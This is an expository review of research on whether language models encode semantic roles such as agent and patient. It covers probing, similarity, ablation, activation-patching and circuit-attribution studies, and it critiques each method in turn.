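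But context helped most with the numbered roles, which follow grammar closely, and least with properties such as awareness. Much of the useful context was nearby. A probe given ordinary word vectors for two words on either side reached 80 to 90% of ELMo's performance on numbered roles. Tenney and colleagues concluded that these models encode syntax more than higher-level meaning. The small gains for agent and patient properties are a little ambiguous, though, because words alone already gave scores of around 80. For example, one can guess with little context that a nurse is aware of what she is doing and a file is not.

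### Roles or grammar?

The 98% figure from Shi and colleagues shows how serious this problem is. In 87.5% of the English cases they counted, the argument depends directly on the predicate in the syntax tree, as all three arguments of *gave* do in the nurse's sentence. In another 6.1%, both depend on the same word, as *she* and *design* depend on *wanted* in *She wanted to design the bridge*. In 4.7%, the predicate depends on its argument, as in *the bridge, which is designed by her*.

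These percentages describe where arguments are in the tree, not which roles they have. Knowing only that *nurse* depends on *gave* isn't enough to tell whether the nurse is the giver. If *nurse* is also the subject, she probably is, because most subjects of active verbs are ARG0s. A probe could therefore get a high score by extracting subjects and objects from a model that represents nothing about agents and patients.

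Testing a probe on passives is not conclusive, because grammar marks them too. The probe could simply learn that the subject of *was given* is not the giver. A harder test would use sentences with the same grammar but different roles. In *The nurse laughed* and *The window broke*, the nurse is ARG0 and the window is ARG1, and only the meaning of the verb distinguishes the two roles. Researchers would also have to test the probe on verbs missing from its training data, to rule out that it had memorised the roles for each verb. They would need to report these results separately, because an overall F1 score combines them with results from many easier cases.

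### Roles in the verb's own hidden state

In *Probing for Predicate Argument Structures in Pretrained Language Models*, Conia and Navigli (2022) gave their probe even less input, only the hidden state at the predicate. From that state, the probe had to predict which roles the sentence filled. For *gave* in the nurse's sentence, the correct output is ARG0, ARG1 and ARG2.

A linear probe had an F1 of 85.7 with BERT, compared with 75.1 for the verb's context-free vector and 72.8 for an untrained BERT. The untrained model probably scored so well because most verbs have an ARG0 or an ARG1, so the probe could guess the common roles. A non-linear probe reached 89.4 with BERT, but it also raised the untrained model's score to 75.9, so most of the improvement came from the probe.

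This is good evidence that a verb's hidden state contains information about its arguments. The sixth to tenth of BERT's twelve layers were the most useful, and multilingual models had the information in similar layers for English and Chinese. Conia and Navigli also used these findings to raise their labeller's F1 from 91.7 to 92.8, by combining the layers of BERT-large in a better way and training the labeller to predict the set of roles as an extra task.

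Two limits matter more for the larger argument. First, the probe predicts which roles are filled, but not who fills them. *The nurse gave the doctor the file* and *The doctor gave the nurse the file* have the same set of roles, so a perfect score wouldn't show that the model can tell the two sentences apart. Second, a probe trained on verbs did poorly on nouns that name events. It scored 63.3, below the 68.5 of a probe trained on nouns with an untrained model. The comparison is slightly unfair because the second probe had seen which roles are common with nouns. Even so, it suggests that BERT does not represent the roles of *give* and *gift* in the same format.

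### Do roles come from pre-training?

A model's hidden states might contain semantic roles because the model picked them up from ordinary text, or because someone later trained it to label them. Griffiths and Musolesi (2026) tried to separate these explanations in *Emergent Semantic Role Understanding in Language Models*. They trained four transformers from scratch to predict the next word in about 103 million tokens of Wikipedia. The models had between 0.4 and 57 million parameters, not counting the embeddings, the vectors a model first looks up for each token.

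They then tested the models on QA-SRL. Each model received a question such as *Who took a walk?*, a separator token and the sentence, and had to mark where the answer starts and ends. F1 measures the word overlap between the marked answer and the correct one, so a partly correct answer gets partial credit.

Griffiths and Musolesi compared three conditions. In the random condition, the transformer layers had never learned anything. In the frozen condition, they had learned from Wikipedia and then stayed fixed. In the fine-tuned condition, all the weights could change while the model learned to answer the questions. The design resembles that of *Infusing Finetuning with Semantic Dependencies* (2020), which compared a probe of the frozen model RoBERTa with a fine-tuned version. The emergence score is the share of the possible improvement over the random model that the frozen model achieves:

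emergence = (frozen F1 − random F1) ÷ (fine-tuned F1 − random F1)

For the largest model, this is (44.7 − 26.1) ÷ (65.8 − 26.1) = 18.6 ÷ 39.7, or 0.47.

| Condition | 0.4M | 3.2M | 18.9M | 56.7M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 24.2 | 25.3 | 25.5 | 26.1 |
| Frozen | 36.4 | 39.6 | 43.6 | 44.7 |
| Fine-tuned | 44.6 | 53.3 | 63.8 | 65.8 |
| Emergence score | 0.60 | 0.51 | 0.47 | 0.47 |

Larger models learned more about roles from pre-training, with the gain rising from about 12 points to nearly 19. The emergence score fell because the gain from fine-tuning rose faster, from about 8 points to 21.

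The largest model got almost half of the possible improvement with its layers frozen, but this gain may not come from pre-training alone, because Griffiths and Musolesi still trained the token embeddings while the model learned to answer questions. In the smallest model, the embeddings contain nearly 4 million parameters, about ten times as many as the frozen layers. This setup is therefore very different from a small probe that only reads hidden states.

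They trained the embeddings because the models had not been trained with the separator token used as a separator, and might not process the input correctly if the embeddings were fixed. They also point out that a word's embedding is the same wherever the word appears. Embeddings alone therefore can't distinguish *the dog bit the child* from *the child bit the dog*, so the frozen layers must help. The random models also had trainable embeddings, which makes the comparison fairer, but those embeddings seem to have started from random values. If so, some of the frozen model's lead could come from what it learned about individual words in pre-training.

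Two further tests remove most of this uncertainty, and both give much weaker results. In the first, Griffiths and Musolesi trained linear probes on the pre-trained model's hidden states, before it had adapted to the questions. F1 ranged from 10 to 26% across layers and model sizes. These scores aren't directly comparable with those in the table, because each probe had only 500 training examples. In a related test, probes on the transformer layers scored about 10 points higher than probes on the embeddings, which suggests that the layers contribute something.

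The second test fixed every embedding except the separator's. The largest pre-trained model then scored 31.6 and its random counterpart 28.0, a gap of 3.6 points instead of 18.6. The gap for the second-largest model was 2.7 points. Both gaps were statistically significant, but the two smaller models showed no significant difference. For the largest model, the emergence formula now gives about 0.10 instead of 0.47. This test may be too strict, because training only one token's embedding leaves the model little room to adapt to an unfamiliar format. The true contribution of the pre-trained layers probably lies between the two figures.

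The grammar problem also remains. *Who took a walk?* has the same structure as *The dog took a long walk*, so a model could find the answer by matching subject to subject. It could answer a *when* question just by finding a date.

### Removing role neurons

Griffiths and Musolesi also tested whether particular neurons matter for particular roles. They selected up to 20 neurons in each layer whose activity distinguished one role from the others. QA-SRL has no PropBank labels, so they used labels from AllenNLP's automatic labeller, some of which are probably wrong. They then set the weights of one role's neurons to zero, fine-tuned the model and measured F1 on questions about that role. The table shows the changes in F1 in percentage points.

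| Neurons removed and role tested | 0.4M | 3.2M | 18.9M | 56.7M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent | −2.9 | −1.9 | +1.9 | +14.4 |
| Time | −2.4 | −4.9 | −2.4 | −4.9 |
| Location | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Manner | +3.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 | +3.8 |

Removing Agent neurons hurt the two smaller models but helped the two larger ones. Griffiths and Musolesi suggest that larger models spread information about agents over many neurons, and that the neurons they removed had started to interfere. Time neurons seemed to matter in models of every size.

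These results are too fragile to support that interpretation. Before any neurons were removed, overall F1 on the questions used for this test was only 2.2, 6.2, 7.6 and 5.4% for the four models, even though the fine-tuned models had scored between 44.6 and 65.8% in the main experiment. Removing neurons from a model that already gets almost every answer wrong is a poor way to find the ones responsible for correct answers. Each result also comes from a single training run.

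The changes may represent very few questions. All the Time figures are multiples of 1/41 and all the Agent figures are multiples of 1/104, as they would be if the test had 41 Time questions and 104 Agent questions, each marked right or wrong. If so, the steady effect of the Time neurons is one or two questions per model, and the 14.4-point jump is 15 questions. The improvement was also not specific to Agent neurons. In the largest model, removing them raised overall F1 by 5.8 points, and removing Manner neurons raised it by 4.6.

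The replications on two existing model families, GPT-2 and Pythia, are more reliable because they include five runs each and a comparison with randomly chosen neurons, whose removal had almost no effect. The table shows how F1 for agents changed.

| Model | Parameters | Change when Agent neurons are removed |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia | 70M | −8.3 ± 1.3 |
| GPT-2 Small | 124M | −9.4 ± 2.1 |
| Pythia | 160M | −1.5 ± 1.1 |
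| GPT-2 Medium | 355M | −0.8 ± 0.7 |
| Pythia | 410M | +0.5 ± 1.5 |

Griffiths and Musolesi say in places that the reversal replicates, but only the weakening does. In the larger models the effect is close to zero, with no sign of a 14-point improvement. They also used a different method for GPT-2 and Pythia, training only the part that marks the answer and then removing the neurons without further training. This tests whether a model relies on the neurons for a skill it already has, while the first method tests whether it can learn the skill without them. The steady effect of Time neurons didn't replicate clearly either. Removing them lowered GPT-2 Medium's score by 3.9 points, but GPT-2 Small's by only 0.5.

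The replications suggest that a small group of neurons matters for agents in some small models. They are weaker evidence that larger models spread the information more widely. Griffiths and Musolesi also removed whole attention and feed-forward layers one at a time, and counted how many accounted for 80% of the total effect on agents. The number rose from 2.3 of 4 in their smallest model to 21.3 of 48 in GPT-2 Medium, but the share fell from 58% to 44%, which looks more like concentration than spreading. All these models are also very small by 2026 standards.

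### Binding words to roles

A hidden state could contain *nurse*, *doctor*, giver and receiver without recording which person goes with which role. Keeping track of the pairs is called binding. The cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky proposed one way to do it in the late 1980s, the tensor product representation. Each word has a filler vector *f* and each role has a role vector *r*. To bind them, one multiplies every number in *f* by every number in *r*, which produces a grid written *f* ⊗ *r*. The sentence is the sum of these grids:

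*f*₁ ⊗ *r*₁ + *f*₂ ⊗ *r*₂ + …

Suppose *nurse* is (2, 1), *doctor* is (1, 3), giver is (1, 0) and receiver is (1, 1). If we leave out the file, the original sentence and its reversal give the following grids, where a semicolon separates the two rows.

| | Nurse gives to doctor | Doctor gives to nurse |
|---|---|---|
| Word bound to giver | (2, 0; 1, 0) | (1, 0; 3, 0) |
| Word bound to receiver | (1, 1; 3, 3) | (2, 2; 1, 1) |
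| Sum | (3, 1; 4, 3) | (3, 2; 4, 1) |

The two sums differ, as they should. If one simply added the word vectors, both sentences would come out as (3, 4).

Recovering the giver requires an "unbinding" vector that gives 1 when multiplied by the giver's role vector and 0 when multiplied by the receiver's. Here (1, −1) works. Multiplying each row of the first sum by it gives 3 − 1 = 2 and 4 − 3 = 1, so the giver is (2, 1), the nurse. Doing the same with the second sum gives (1, 3), the doctor. A linear probe performs the same kinds of operation, so if a model did store sentences this way, one could calculate the probe's weights instead of training it.

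In *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (August 2026), Zhang and McCoy generated 29,645 sentences of the form *the actor will see the chef* from 77 occupations and five verbs. They then learned filler and role vectors whose combination came as close as possible to a model's representation of each sentence. In three large language models, this approximation captured 64 to 74% of the variation in the hidden state at the final full stop. In three embedding models, which turn a whole sentence into one vector, it captured 90% or more.

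They calculated probes for the subject, verb and object from these vectors, without training the probes separately. For an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, the calculated probes identified the subject in 99.70% of new sentences and the object in 98.31%, compared with 99.93% and 99.87% for ordinary trained probes. Guessing among the 77 occupations would be right about 1% of the time. The calculated subject probe was less accurate on ModernBERT, at 89.61% compared with 99.26% for a trained probe. Because the subject and object probes share one set of word vectors, the results suggest that a model represents a word such as *actor* similarly whether it is the subject or the object.

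Zhang and McCoy also changed the models' hidden states. In one experiment, they gave a model a sentence saying that an actor would see a student, followed by a passive restatement to complete with the person who did the seeing. They calculated the difference between having an actor and a linguist as the subject, and used it to alter the hidden state. This shifted the model's answer almost exactly as much as copying in the hidden state from a sentence about a linguist. Across layers and word positions in OLMo-2-13B, the effects of the two methods correlated at 0.9998. This goes beyond ordinary probing because the calculated structure predicts how the model behaves as well as what its hidden states contain.

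However, the roles in these experiments are subject, verb and object, not agent and patient. In every sentence used to build the probes, the subject is also the agent and the first person mentioned, so the results would look the same whichever of these the model represents. A passive sentence such as *the chef will be seen by the actor* would separate the agent from the other two, because the chef is the subject and comes first but the actor does the seeing.

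## Do models keep "who did what to whom" apart from wording and word order?

Even a passive sentence is a fair test of roles only if common sense doesn't reveal them. In *The ball was kicked by the boy*, the reader hardly needs the grammar, because balls don't kick. In *The chef was pushed by the painter*, either person could have pushed the other, so only the grammar shows who did it. Psycholinguists call sentences like the second one reversible.

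Ordinary text is a weak test because a model can guess many roles from plausibility. *Event Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Kauf, Ivanova and colleagues, 2023) reports that models reject impossible events, such as a laptop buying a teacher, more reliably than merely unlikely ones. Reversible sentences remove the help from plausibility because either participant could fill either role. They also test a property that *Compositionality and Sentence Meaning* (Fodor, De Deyne and Suzuki, 2025) describes as basic to understanding language: anyone who understands *John loves Mary* must also understand *Mary loves John*.

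### Swapped roles against changed grammar

In *Do Large Language Models know who did what to whom?*, Denning, Guo and colleagues wrote 94 sentences such as *The lawyer saved the author*, with four variants of each, and ran them all through BERT, GPT-2 small, Llama 2 (7 billion parameters) and Persimmon (8 billion). They represented each sentence by one hidden state, taken from the special token before the first word in BERT and from the final full stop in the other models.

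They then measured how close each variant was to the original, using cosine similarity. This is the cosine of the angle between two lists of numbers, *a* and *b*:

cosine similarity = (*a* · *b*) ÷ (|*a*| |*b*|)

It is 1 if the lists point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. The table shows the order of the variants, which was the same in all four models.

| Variant of *The lawyer saved the author* | Example | Closeness in the models | Similarity as rated by people |
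|---|---|---|---|
| Roles swapped | *The author saved the lawyer* | 1st | low |
| Passive | *The author was saved by the lawyer* | 2nd | high |
| Near-synonyms | *The attorney rescued the writer* | 3rd | high |
| All three changes | *The attorney was rescued by the writer* | 4th | low |

The sentence with swapped roles was closer to the original than the passive was, with *z* scores from 6.86 to 8.34 (anything above about 2 is unlikely to be chance). This held for an estimated 95 to 100% of sentence sets in BERT and 77 to 91% in Llama 2. Wording also mattered more than roles, since the swapped sentence was closer to the original than the near-synonyms were, even though the near-synonyms describe almost the same event as the original.

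Participants, recruited through a university, rated the similarity of sentence pairs from 1 to 100. They rated the passive much closer to the original than the swap (*z* = 9.27), and the swap no closer than the sentence with all three changes.

A summary checker that compares sentence vectors like these would score a summary that reverses who saved whom higher than one that correctly uses the passive. Comparing role labels would avoid that mistake, as long as the labeller handled the passive correctly.

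### What cosine similarity can't show

Cosine similarity measures how much of the hidden state two sentences share, so a feature that takes up little of that state has little effect on the score, even if the model encodes the feature clearly. The experiment therefore doesn't show that the models fail to represent roles.

Suppose a hidden state has only three numbers. The first represents the words, the second is 2 for an active sentence and −2 for a passive, and the third is 1 if the lawyer is the agent and −1 if the author is.

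| Sentence | Hidden state | Cosine similarity to the original |
|---|---|---|
| Original | (3, 2, 1) | 1 |
| Passive | (3, −2, 1) | 6 ÷ 14 = 0.43 |
| Roles swapped | (3, 2, −1) | 12 ÷ 14 = 0.86 |

The swap is twice as close as the passive, but the third number gives the correct agent every time. Denning and colleagues rescaled every hidden unit to prevent a related problem, in which a few very active units dominate the result. Rescaling doesn't help if many units represent syntax and few represent roles.

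Language models can represent a word's grammatical role fairly separately from the word itself. According to *Everyone Was Right* (2026), in the deepest layer of several models, removing the direction that distinguishes grammatical roles preserved more than 99% of the variation due to word identity. Those roles are subject and object rather than agent and patient.

Wu, Yu and colleagues (2024) also used cosine similarity in *The Semantic Hub Hypothesis* but reached a more positive result. They compared sentences such as *Eleanor sold Evelyn the cake* with logical forms that list Eleanor as the agent of the selling and Evelyn as the recipient. They then swapped the two names in the logical form. Both forms contain the same words and notation, so a model that did not represent roles should place both equally close to the sentence.

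Across 2,233 sentences, the hidden states of the Llama models were closer to the correct logical form. They were still closer when Wu and colleagues shuffled its parts, which makes it less likely that the models were only matching the order of the names. The data also contain similar numbers of active and passive sentences. BLOOM, an older multilingual model, did little better than chance.

The two findings are compatible. Denning and colleagues made roles compete with syntax, and syntax had the stronger effect. Wu and colleagues kept the words and notation constant, so the weaker effect of roles could show. Their test is the better one for finding out whether a model has the information at all, while the result from Denning and colleagues is more relevant to whether overall similarity is a safe guide to meaning.

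Wu and colleagues also tried to read the names of roles directly from Llama 3. They treated the hidden state just before a person's name as if it came from the last layer, and compared the scores it produced for the words *agent*, *recipient* and *theme*. The word *agent* almost always scored highest, whatever the correct role. The correct role scored highest only after they subtracted each word's average score, and Llama 2 didn't show this pattern. This is weaker evidence, because a preceding word such as *by* or *to* often reveals the role of the next name.

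### Twelve ways to give someone milk

Roles might occupy only a small part of the hidden state, so Denning and colleagues ran a second experiment to look for them there. They wrote 1,200 sentences in 50 sets. Each set uses 12 constructions, from *The man gave the woman the milk* to *It was the woman who the milk was given to by the man*, and repeats each one with giver and receiver swapped.

Using 12 constructions makes it harder for a classifier to succeed by relying on wording and word order. With only simple actives and passives, it could learn that the roles match if the two people appear in opposite orders and just one sentence contains *by*, but no such rule works for all 12.

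They first repeated the similarity test. In every model except BERT, sentences with the same roles were closer than sentences with opposite roles if they differed in only one grammatical feature, as in *gave the woman the milk* and *gave the milk to the woman*. With two or three differences, this advantage disappeared, and in GPT-2 it reversed. The models therefore had some sensitivity to roles, but larger changes in syntax outweighed it.

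In the main test, Denning and colleagues subtracted one sentence's hidden state from the other's in each pair, and trained a linear classifier to decide from the difference whether the roles were the same or opposite. They trained it on 10 constructions and tested it on the other two, repeating this for all 66 possible held-out pairs. Guessing would be right half the time.

Most accuracies were below 60%. The best layer, GPT-2's fifth, averaged about 63%, but ranged from 32% to 99.5% depending on the constructions tested. For nearly 35% of the choices, it did no better than chance. As a rough comparison, 70.3% of the people in the study rated same-role pairs as more similar than opposite-role pairs.

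### Could the classifier have found the roles?

The classifier may have had an impossible task. Suppose a model represents roles perfectly, with a number that is +1 if the man is the giver and −1 if the woman is. Subtracting one sentence's number from the other's gives these results:

| Giver in first sentence | Giver in second sentence | Roles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| man (+1) | man (+1) | same | 0 |
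| woman (−1) | woman (−1) | same | 0 |
| man (+1) | woman (−1) | opposite | +2 |
| woman (−1) | man (+1) | opposite | −2 |

A linear classifier uses a single cut-off, so it can't separate the "same" pairs in the middle from the "opposite" pairs on both sides. A cut-off at 1 gets the first three rows right and the last one wrong, for 75% accuracy.

This limit also applies when the model uses more than a single number. A linear classifier effectively gives each sentence a score and subtracts one score from the other. If it always subtracts in the same order, say the active from the passive, the differences for the two "same" pairs add up to the same total as those for the two "opposite" pairs, so it can't put both "same" pairs above the cut-off and both "opposite" pairs below it. Joining the two hidden states end to end, which Denning and colleagues also tried, has the same limit.

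But the order of subtraction matters. If the sentence with the man as giver always comes first in an opposite pair, the difference is always +2 and one cut-off is enough. Denning and colleagues don't say which order they used. An accuracy of 99.5% would be impossible with a fixed order of constructions, so the task must sometimes have been solvable. The flaw is therefore possible but not proven. A cleaner experiment would train a classifier to identify the giver in a single sentence, or give it the size of the difference without its sign.

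### Roles in attention

Denning and colleagues got better results from BERT's attention heads. For each sentence, they recorded how strongly each head connected the two people, the verb and the milk, and trained a classifier on pairs of these records. The best of the 144 heads, in the eleventh layer, was 79% accurate. Its accuracy fell only from 80.1% with no grammatical differences to 78.4% with three.

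In this head, the verb and the milk both attended more to the giver than to the receiver, and the receiver attended more to the giver than vice versa. This held in most constructions, whether or not the giver was the subject.

The contrast between attention heads and hidden states is less clear than it looks, because Denning and colleagues picked out the verb and its participants for the attention classifier but gave the other classifier only the hidden state of one token. Attention heads also pass information into the hidden states of the words they connect. If the verb attends mainly to the giver in BERT, information about the giver could reach the verb's hidden state without being easy to read from the token that represents the whole sentence. However, the researchers also checked verb tokens and averages over all tokens, at least for the simpler sentences of the first experiment, and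 found much the same pattern of similarity.

Denning and colleagues could run the attention test only on BERT, because the other three models can't attend to later words. All four models are old, and the newest dates from 2023. They avoided models trained further on human feedback because they wanted to know what word prediction alone teaches. Their results are therefore weak evidence about the assistants people use now.

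### Surprise at the wrong verb

Plausibility spoils a test if it lets a model answer without using the grammar, but it can also make a good test. *The customer that the waitress served* describes an ordinary event, while *the waitress that the customer served* describes an odd one. Both phrases have the same words before the verb, so a model has to track who served whom to assign *served* a lower probability in the odd phrase.

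Researchers measure this with surprisal:

surprisal = −log₂ P(word | preceding words)

A word's surprisal is higher when a model gives it a lower probability, so *served* has a surprisal of 3 bits at a probability of 1/8 and 6 bits at 1/64. *A Psycholinguistic Evaluation of Language Models' Sensitivity to Argument Roles* (Lee, Nair and Feldman, 2024) tested models on role reversals from experiments on human readers. The models could distinguish plausible verbs from implausible ones, but none reproduced the selective pattern found in people.

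Denning and colleagues cite this study as evidence that a linear classifier can read plausibility from hidden states. But a low score on the surprisal test is ambiguous, because a model might correctly represent that the customer did the serving but not that this is unusual.

Tests with made-up verbs don't require such knowledge. A model that learns a new verb from active sentences should be able to use it in the passive. *Examining form-based linguistic productivity in people and large language models* (2026) describes a 2023 study in which BERT-family models failed to do this when the nouns gave no hint about which should be the subject.

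### A newer probe

A more recent experiment found roles in hidden states across active and passive wording. In *Polar probe linearly decodes semantic structures from LLMs*, Diego-Simón, Orhan and colleagues (2026) gave Llama-3.1-8B short descriptions of who followed or helped whom, such as *The pilot follows the teacher. The farmer is helped by the teacher.* They randomly chose active or passive wording for each sentence and varied the sentence order. After the sentences, they listed all the people in a fixed order and took the hidden states from that list, so neither the order of mention nor the distance between names could reveal who did what to whom.

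The probe converts the model's hidden state for each person into a shorter list of numbers, then subtracts one person's list from the other's. The length of the difference should show how closely the two people are connected, and its direction should show the relation. If *pilot* minus *teacher* points in the learned direction for *follows*, the pilot is the follower, and if it points the opposite way, the teacher is. *The pilot follows the teacher* and *The teacher is followed by the pilot* should therefore give the same direction, while swapping the roles should reverse it.

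The probe worked best in the middle layers. Diego-Simón and colleagues scored it with a rank correlation, which is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for none. Across role descriptions and four other kinds of structure, such as family trees, the probe scored about 0.8 on whether two items were related and 0.5 to 0.7 on how they were related. With an untrained version of the same model, both scores were close to zero. The probe's scores fell only modestly on descriptions with new verbs, *pursue* and *assist*.

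This is stronger evidence than a high score on ordinary text, because active and passive sentences with the same meaning had to give the same result. It also suggests that the final full stop may have been the wrong place for Denning and colleagues to look. But adding just two people to the descriptions cut the score for relation type by more than half, and new names hurt performance much more than new verbs did. The prompt also included an instruction to work out the interactions, which a normal sentence does not. And because the probe learned a separate direction for each relation, the result doesn't show that the model has a general category of agent that covers both following and helping.

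### Do the answers follow the meaning?

Hidden states matter less to most users than whether a model's answers change with the meaning of a text. Chaturvedi and colleagues call this semantic faithfulness. In their formal definition, T is a text, Q is a question about it and M_T is the model's representation of the text. The symbol ⊨ means "supports the answer". If the text makes two answers φ and ψ equivalent, and two questions Q and Q′ equivalent, a semantically faithful model must meet two conditions:

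1. T, Q ⊨ φ if and only if M_T, Q ⊨ ψ
2. M_T, Q ⊨ ψ if and only if M_T, Q′ ⊨ ψ

The first condition means that the model gives an answer exactly when the text supports it. The second means that rewording the question makes no difference. After reading that the nurse gave the doctor the file, for example, a model should give the same answer to *Who did the nurse give the file to?* and *Who received the file from the nurse?*

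Chaturvedi and colleagues tested the first condition by changing the text in two ways. In the deletion test, they removed the sentences that supported the answer, then added the answer back as a loose word or phrase. For instance, *Alan works in an office. He goes to a nearby park after work* became *Alan works in an office. park.* A model asked where Alan goes after work should now reply that it doesn't know. Six models from the BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet families, all trained on the question-answering dataset CoQA, still gave the old answer in 44 to 58% of cases.

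Training on examples with deletions reduced this to between 5 and 6%, with little loss on the original questions. Some of the improvement was superficial, because the retrained BERT models had partly learned to detect the answer as a stray word. When the answer appeared in a complete but irrelevant sentence instead, they still gave it in 33 to 36% of cases, compared with about 6% for the retrained RoBERTa models.

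In the negation test, Chaturvedi and colleagues rewrote 275 stories to reverse the correct answer to a yes-or-no question. RoBERTa-large's accuracy fell from 94.2 to 72.7%, and the other five models also lost roughly 20 points. The accuracy of two InstructGPT models, which OpenAI had trained to follow instructions, fell further, from 88.0 to 61.1% and from 94.2 to 61.5%, although the paper describes both drops as about 20%.

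Some of the rewritten stories don't clearly reverse the answer. In one, a door that someone had apparently kicked in became an open door, "leaving the possibility that the killers had been invited in". The expected answer to whether someone broke into the house changed to *no*, but *unknown* would be just as reasonable. The tests also involve much more than roles, because they measure whether models notice missing or contradictory evidence.

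Only their third test isolates predicate-argument structure, taken broadly to include which object has which property. They wrote 130 one-sentence stories, such as the one about a blue car and a red house, and asked about the colours in two ways. The table shows accuracy in per cent.

| Model | *Was the car red?* | *Was there a red car?* |
|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 50.0 | 69.4 |
| BERT-large | 95.2 | 77.3 |
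| RoBERTa-large | 99.4 | 95.0 |
| InstructGPT (text-davinci-002) | 99.6 | 93.8 |
| InstructGPT (text-davinci-003) | 100 | 100 |

BERT-base answered *no* to every question in the first form. BERT-large did well on the first form but much worse on the second because of the word *there*. When Chaturvedi and colleagues replaced it with *the*, producing the ungrammatical *Was the a red car?*, accuracy rose to 98.1%.

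The newer InstructGPT model made no mistakes, so by the early 2020s a language model could pass this test without explicit role labels. Chaturvedi and colleagues still doubted that InstructGPT relied on sentence structure, because an extra space in the prompt could reverse the older version's answer. They also doubted it because the newer version sometimes replied *not necessarily* instead of *no*. Colours are also easier to test than reversible verbs, because the adjective is next to its noun. A harder test would be to tell a model that the author was saved by the lawyer, and then ask whether the author saved anyone.

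## Do models use semantic roles when they predict the next word?

A probe can show that a hidden state contains information about roles, but it can't show that the information affects the next word, because later layers may not use it. This limit also applies to the classifiers in *Do Large Language Models know who did what to whom?*, including the one that worked on BERT's attention heads.

To test for use, researchers can remove part of the model, as Griffiths and Musolesi did with their role neurons, or replace a hidden state with its counterpart from another prompt. The second method is called activation patching. For the nurse's sentence it would work like this:

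1. Run the model on *The nurse gave the doctor the file. The person who has the file is the* and save its hidden states. The next word should be *doctor*.
2. Run it on the reversal, where the next word should be *nurse*.
3. Run the reversal again, but replace one hidden state with the saved one from the same layer and position.
4. See whether the answer moves towards *doctor*. If it does, the replaced state affects the answer.

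Patching replaces the entire hidden state, including information about the word's identity and position as well as any semantic role. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) notes this limit in an experiment on repeated names, where patching could not show whether repetition, the name itself or some other feature caused the effect.

### Information that probes find and the output ignores

One way round this problem is to use pairs of prompts that differ in only one respect, as Darade and Thorat (2026), in *Represented Is Not Computed*, did. They trained three small transformers to convert numbers to other bases. Given a number N, a base B and a position D, the model has to produce the digit at position D, counting from zero on the right. For N = 255 and B = 16, the digits at positions 0 and 1 are both 15, because 255 = 15 × 16 + 15. The standard formula is:

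digit = ⌊N ÷ B^D⌋ mod B

One way to do the task is to calculate B^D, divide N by it, round down, and take the remainder after division by B. The models were right 99.83% of the time on new combinations of number and base, and linear probes recovered these intermediate results from their hidden states. From the hidden state at D, a probe predicted N ÷ B^D with an R² of 0.96, where 1 is a perfect fit. This suggests, but does not show, that the model does the division there and passes the result on.

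Patching showed otherwise. Darade and Thorat replaced what the answer positions receive from D with what they receive in a second prompt.

| What differs in the second prompt | Answer stays the same | Answer switches to that of the second prompt |
|---|---|---|
| N only | 100% | 0% |
| B only | 100% | 0% |
| D only | 0% | 99.84% |

If the model had passed on N ÷ B^D, changing N or B should also have changed the answer, but only changing D did. The probes had also recovered much of the same information from untrained networks, in some cases nearly as well as from trained ones. Darade and Thorat suggest that a transformer may compute results it doesn't use because it applies the same weights at every position, so a calculation useful at one position may also run at others.

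A wider search of the models' attention routes suggested that N, B and D mostly reach the answer positions separately. Darade and Thorat did not work out what happens there, so the models may still do the division there. But the experiment shows that a probe can badly mislead even when the task is exact and the model almost never makes mistakes.

### From patching to edge attribution

Darade and Thorat used patching on one route. Searching a whole model this way is slow because every layer and position needs its own run (*Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, 2026). Edge attribution is faster and estimates the effect of every connection from a handful of runs.

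An edge is a connection that carries the output of one component *u*, such as an attention head, to another component *v*. The estimate combines two lists of numbers. The first, Δ*ᵤ*, is the change in *u*'s output when a second prompt replaces the first. The other, *ḡᵥ*, is how sensitive the model's error is to each part of *v*'s input. Multiplying the lists item by item and adding up the results gives the score:

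score(*u* → *v*) = Δ*ᵤ* · *ḡᵥ*

If Δ*ᵤ* is (2, −1) and *ḡᵥ* is (0.3, 0.1), the score is 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5, so the error should rise by about 0.5 if *v* received *u*'s output from the second prompt. If the error is the negative natural logarithm of the correct word's probability, a rise of 0.5 means that probability falls by about 39%.

Sensitivity at a single point can be misleading, because a component may be so strongly active that small changes to its input have no effect even though a large change would. Integrated gradients reduces this problem by averaging sensitivity over several blends of the two prompts.

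The scores are still approximations, so researchers check the highest-scoring edges by running them as a circuit with the rest of the model switched off. The formula for circuit faithfulness is:

faithfulness = (M(C) − M(∅)) ÷ (M(E) − M(∅))

Here M measures performance, such as how often the model picks the right next word. C means only the circuit's edges are active, E means all edges are active, and ∅ means none are.

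### Circuits for eight roles

Aljaafari and colleagues (Findings of ACL, July 2026) used this method to look for semantic role circuits. They wrote pairs of unfinished sentences that differ only in a preposition. For example, *The courier delivered the package to the* should continue with a goal, such as *office*, while *The courier delivered the package with the* should continue with an instrument, such as *truck*. The study covered eight roles: goal, source, path, location, time, topic, instrument and beneficiary.

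They tested Pythia models with 14 million, 410 million and 1 billion parameters, and a Llama model with 1 billion. They kept only the pairs for which a model chose the expected word both times, which left about 6,000 to 8,000 per model. For each role, they took the 200 highest-scoring edges as the circuit. The components these edges connect are the circuit's nodes, and a node's "attribution mass" is the total size of the scores on its edges.

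Aljaafari and colleagues found that 20 nodes in Pythia-1B accounted for 89 to 92% of the attribution mass for the four semantic roles they focused on. The circuits seemed to form gradually during training, and circuits in different models shared some nodes. The researchers conclude that language models form compact mechanisms for abstract semantic structure.

The experiment tests only whether a model predicts the right kind of noun after a preposition. The eight roles don't include agent or patient, and in both prompts the courier is the agent and the package is the theme, so the results can't show whether the model tracks who did what to whom.

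### Roles or prepositions?

A model might do that without representing the event. In ordinary text, *with the* often comes before a tool and *to the* before a place or person. Aljaafari and colleagues also chose nouns that were likely in one role and unlikely in the others. One of their example prompts, *The driver sent the wall about the*, hardly describes an event, but *plan* is still a reasonable guess for the next word.

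The method makes this problem worse. According to *When Models Decide and When They Bind* (2026), the altered prompt in a patching experiment essentially defines the task. These models process text from left to right, so their hidden states before the preposition are identical in the two prompts, and Δ*ᵤ* is zero there. The scores therefore measure only the effects of changing the preposition. A component would get a score whether it combines the preposition with the verb or responds to the preposition alone.

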